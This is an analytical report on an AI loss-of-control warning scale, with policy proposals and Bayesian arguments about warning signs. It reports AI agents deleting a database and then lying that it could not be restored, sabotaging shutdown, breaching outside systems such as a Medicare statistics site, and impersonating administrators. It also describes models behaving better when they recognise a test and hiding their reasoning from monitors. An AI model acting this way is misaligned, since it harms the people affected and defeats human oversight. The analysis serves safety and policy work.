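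The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) offers a simpler test for the upper levels. A situation moves from Level 3 to Level 4 when people can no longer reverse it. People stopped all the incidents that the institute rated in August, so this test rules out Level 4 for them. The test is sensible, but it can conflict with counting indicators, because an agent might show three of them in an hour and still be easy to switch off.

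An older case suggests that the Institute for Security and Technology doesn't apply its counting rules literally. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It then created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The February report finds deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case and a similar one. If two indicators in one system were enough for Level 3, the world had probably reached that level before the scale existed. The institute's website summary also omits the two-indicator rule but keeps the three-indicator rule for Level 4.

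Level 3 fits the full criteria best. The institute may have had good reasons to choose Level 2, such as the disabled safeguards or its wish to avoid the alarmism it saw in other commentary. Grabo, who insisted that warning was a matter of judgement, would probably have defended the institute's right to override a count. But she would also have wanted to see the reasons, because without them an official can't tell whether the judgement was a mistake.

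### What the later disclosures changed

More incidents came to light after the rating. Moody (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board to work together on tasks, and impersonated one of its administrators. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. Kapoor and Narayanan mention another case in which agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malware.

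In September the Australian government began investigating a breach of a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into the site during a test run that involved research into public spending on medicines. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that the company had no indication that the agent had accessed anyone's personal details.

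This breach matters for the rating because the agent was doing ordinary research, gathering information about medicines. The agents in Anthropic's and the British tests were doing cybersecurity exercises, so a sceptic could say that they had taken an instruction to hack too far, but that explanation doesn't work here. The breach strengthens the case for Level 3, whose description includes consistent patterns across different uses. It gives little support for Level 4 and none for Level 5.

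By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most of them dated from May or June. They are evidence that the August rating was based on an incomplete record, but they don't show that the danger grew between August and October. A rise in the level in October would have reflected events from the spring.

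Counts of incidents are hard to interpret for a similar reason. According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the Loss of Control Observatory counted over 300 reports for July, nearly twice as many as for June. AI systems may have misbehaved nearly twice as often, but more people may also have been using agents, and the news about Hugging Face may have prompted people to report things they would previously have ignored. To distinguish these explanations, the observatory would need to know how many tasks agents carried out each month.

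The institute doesn't appear to have published a new warning level since August. Its most recent commentary, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), argues that people's ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with AI's abilities. If that is right, four months at the same warning level isn't very reassuring.

### How much the indicators reveal

Some of the institute's indicators have low diagnostic value because they have appeared in systems that could not have threatened anyone. In research published in 2022, an agent learned to play a simple video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end. This is a clear example of goal misgeneralisation, but the agent could do nothing except play the game.

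The institute also counts insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Human programmers write insecure code too. Such flaws are a problem for companies that use the code, but they are very weak evidence of whether anyone is about to lose control of AI.

A behaviour that is common among harmless systems is weak evidence of danger. Suppose harmless systems show it 79% of the time, as o3 did in the initial shutdown trials. This assumes that o3 is harmless, which its record so far suggests. Even if every dangerous system shows the behaviour, the likelihood ratio is only 100/79, or about 1.27. Seeing it in another system under the same conditions would then raise a 2% probability of danger to 2.5% at most. The researchers found that clearer instructions to allow shutdown made sabotage rarer, so sabotage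 that persists despite clear instructions is likely to be a better indicator.

The fake identities in the British tests are probably even stronger evidence. The UK AI Security Institute described them as the first clear appearance of risks from autonomy and deception in a real-world setting without specific prompting. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of dangerous systems and 3% of harmless ones would do something similar. That ratio of 10 would raise a 2% probability that the system is dangerous to about 17%. A warning system that counts indicators gives the same weight to the game-playing agent and the fake identities.

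Another objection is that the incidents reveal more about people than about AI. The National Interest (2026) argued that someone at OpenAI had turned down the safety limits, someone had designed the test environment, and someone had supplied the tool that let the agents reach the internet. Each decision was preventable. The Institute for Security and Technology accepts part of this, noting that all the incidents involved disabled safeguards, a route to the internet and no real-time monitoring. It also asks what instructions the agents had received, because without them nobody can tell how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from a badly written task.

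The objection is right about the causes, but it offers only limited reassurance. People will keep making configuration mistakes, and an AI system that breaks into other organisations whenever someone makes one is not under reliable control. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the cybersecurity experts and the AI safety researchers.

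Defenders of warning systems have a good reason to collect even weak signs. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a veteran of counterterrorism writes that signs of danger are often visible before a disaster, but that people lack the ability to assemble them into a picture compelling enough to make others act. In the summer's events, for example, Hugging Face, Anthropic and the British testers each saw only their own incidents. By comparing the three accounts, the institute could show officials, without using a numbered warning level, that the same indicator had appeared in all of them within a few weeks.

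### When a test finds nothing

Officials also need to know how reassured to be when testers find no warning signs. That depends partly on whether the AI system can recognise a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, found that the written reasoning of advanced models often showed awareness of being evaluated. The models acted covertly less often when they were aware of it than when they weren't.

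The effect on the evidence can be large. Take the earlier indicator that appeared in 80% of dangerous cases and 20% of harmless ones, with a starting probability of 2%. Now suppose that systems of both kinds sometimes recognise the test, and never show the indicator when they do:

| Share of tests the system recognises | Probability of danger if the indicator appears | Probability of danger if it doesn't |
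|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Half | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| Nine in ten | 7.5% | 1.9% |

A sighting is as strong evidence as it was before, because recognition makes sightings rarer by the same proportion in both groups. But a clean result becomes almost worthless, lowering the probability only from 2% to 1.9% if the AI recognises nine tests in ten. Officials should therefore take a sighting seriously but not be much reassured by a clean result.

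Rare behaviour causes the same difficulty even if the AI system never recognises a test. The six runs that Anthropic found amount to about one in 23,500. An evaluator who watched 1,000 similar runs would have a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Manipulation can also be hard to find. In one study, models learned to target the 2% of users who were vulnerable and behaved well with everyone else. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would have included no vulnerable users more than a third of the time.

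Testers can sometimes make up for this by reading a model's reasoning, and the institute lists missing or inconsistent reasoning as a sign of scheming. But this method is getting weaker. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. The testers concluded that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

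A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In Anthropic's tests, one Claude model wrongly concluded that the real internet was part of an exercise, and its software ran on real people's computers as a result. This is a concern for developers who train models to behave well in any situation that looks real, because a model may misjudge which situations are real.

### Lessons from America's colour-coded alerts

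The institute lists several models for its scale, including Britain's terrorism threat levels and DEFCON, the US military's scale of readiness. The scale has the same levels, colours and labels as another model the institute cites, the US government's severity scale for cyber incidents. The institute doesn't mention the colour-coded terrorism warnings that the US government gave the public from 2002 to 2011, which ran from green for "low" through blue, yellow and orange to red for "severe".

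The terrorism level never fell below yellow. The government raised it to orange for the whole country five times in 2002 and 2003, and later for particular places or industries. It used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. Each national orange alert put pressure on cities to pay for extra policing, but the public usually learned little about where an attack might happen or what to do. Many people also suspected that politics influenced the level.

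A review panel found in 2009 that the public was at best indifferent to the system. The government ended it two years later and replaced it with alerts that describe a specific threat, recommend actions and expire on a stated date unless officials renew them.

The old system was useful inside government because federal agencies had to take set protective measures at each level. It worked much worse for people who had no such instructions, and readers of the institute's scale currently have none. The scale's published criteria are an advantage over the terrorism alerts because they let outsiders check and dispute a rating. But the criteria contain no rule for lowering the level. The 2022 game experiment will always have happened, so the world can never return to Level 0. If old production incidents also count forever, the level will tend to rise whether or not AI is becoming safer.

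It would help to give each rating an expiry date. The institute could review the rating after three months and count only incidents from the previous year, plus older ones where nobody has fixed the danger. It could also publish a sentence on what would raise or lower the level. A minister would learn more from "Level 2, rising to 3 if an agent attacks an outside system during ordinary customer use" than from a yellow rating alone.

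### Grading severity and persistence

Another of the institute's models, the World Health Organization's old scale for pandemics, measured the wrong thing because it tracked how far a virus had spread rather than how severe it was. In 2009 the organisation moved to its highest phase for swine flu because the virus was spreading in several regions. Many people thought the highest phase meant the most dangerous disease, although most cases were mild.

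The AI scale mixes the two. Several harmless incidents in different companies could raise the level, and so could one terrible incident. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research separate the outcome from the signs that lead up to it. They grade loss of control by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. They then place 12 scenarios from earlier research on a chart and divide loss of control into three degrees:

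| Degree | Harm | Can people contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Fairly easily |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | As severe as possible, such as human extinction | No |

On the public evidence, all the 2026 incidents would count as deviations. This classification clearly shows an official how bad things have been so far, which the institute's level obscures. It doesn't predict what is coming, and Stix and colleagues don't estimate the likelihood of any scenario. The two scales are best used together, so that a minister might hear that the harm has been minor but the signs are becoming more common.

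The Apollo method uses economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, which makes it hard to distinguish a costly failure that ends in a day from a less costly one that nobody can undo. Stix and colleagues warn that the boundaries between their degrees of loss of control are not exact.

Some such grading is necessary because existing definitions differ so widely. A US Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, counts as loss of control any case where an AI system pursues goals different from those its designers intended. Taken literally, that includes the game-playing agent. The international review's much stricter definition would exclude every incident of 2026. Stix and colleagues worry that this confusion will lead people to raise false alarms over events that fall short of loss of control, and make officials sceptical of the real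 danger.

### Who acts at each level

The institute hopes its levels will prompt people to act, but it hasn't yet attached actions to them. RAND had identified this gap the year before. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for deciding when an incident should set off an emergency response. They recommend separate tasks for AI developers and governments. Neither organisation has assigned these tasks to levels, but a government could start with something like this:

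| Level | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Improve tests and share the results | Agree on a definition and on criteria for detection |
| 2 | Report incidents and warn the people affected | Require reports and protect whistleblowers |
| 3 | Cut permissions for similar systems and rehearse containment | Investigate independently and coordinate with other countries |
| 4 | Isolate or shut down the affected systems | Activate emergency plans and trace the computing power involved |
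| 5 | Help the authorities with whatever still works | Protect essential services and try to regain control |

When each level specifies actions, officials can sometimes act before agreeing on the level. An official who can't decide between Level 2 and Level 3 should still require companies to report incidents, since both levels call for it. She needs to decide only before ordering companies to remove permissions from similar systems, which would cost the companies much more.

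Operators should take some precautions whatever the warning level. Stix and colleagues advise them to remove any access or permission that an AI system's task doesn't require. An agent studying medicine prices rarely needs the freedom to explore a government's computers. Removing that access takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to decide whether the agent is scheming. By Level 4, it may be too late to start planning. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

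The Medicare breach shows why incidents should be reported early. It happened in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). No warning level could have helped Australian officials during those months, because they didn't know there was an incident to rate. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays and worries in Canberra as well. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer later apologised to members of Parliament.

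These plans need to cover victims too. By December 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a playbook for dealing with rogue AI agents. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The owners of the fifteen computers in Anthropic's test had no contract with Anthropic and no reason to expect trouble from it.

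A public warning level also depends on what companies choose to reveal. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*, observes that companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which they are scrutinized. Anthropic found its six runs because it searched more than 141,000. A company that never searched would have had nothing to disclose and would have looked safer. If higher warning levels bring stricter rules, companies will have even less reason to search. Governments can weaken the incentive not to search by requiring every large developer to do the same kind of search, and by punishing concealment more heavily than the incidents.
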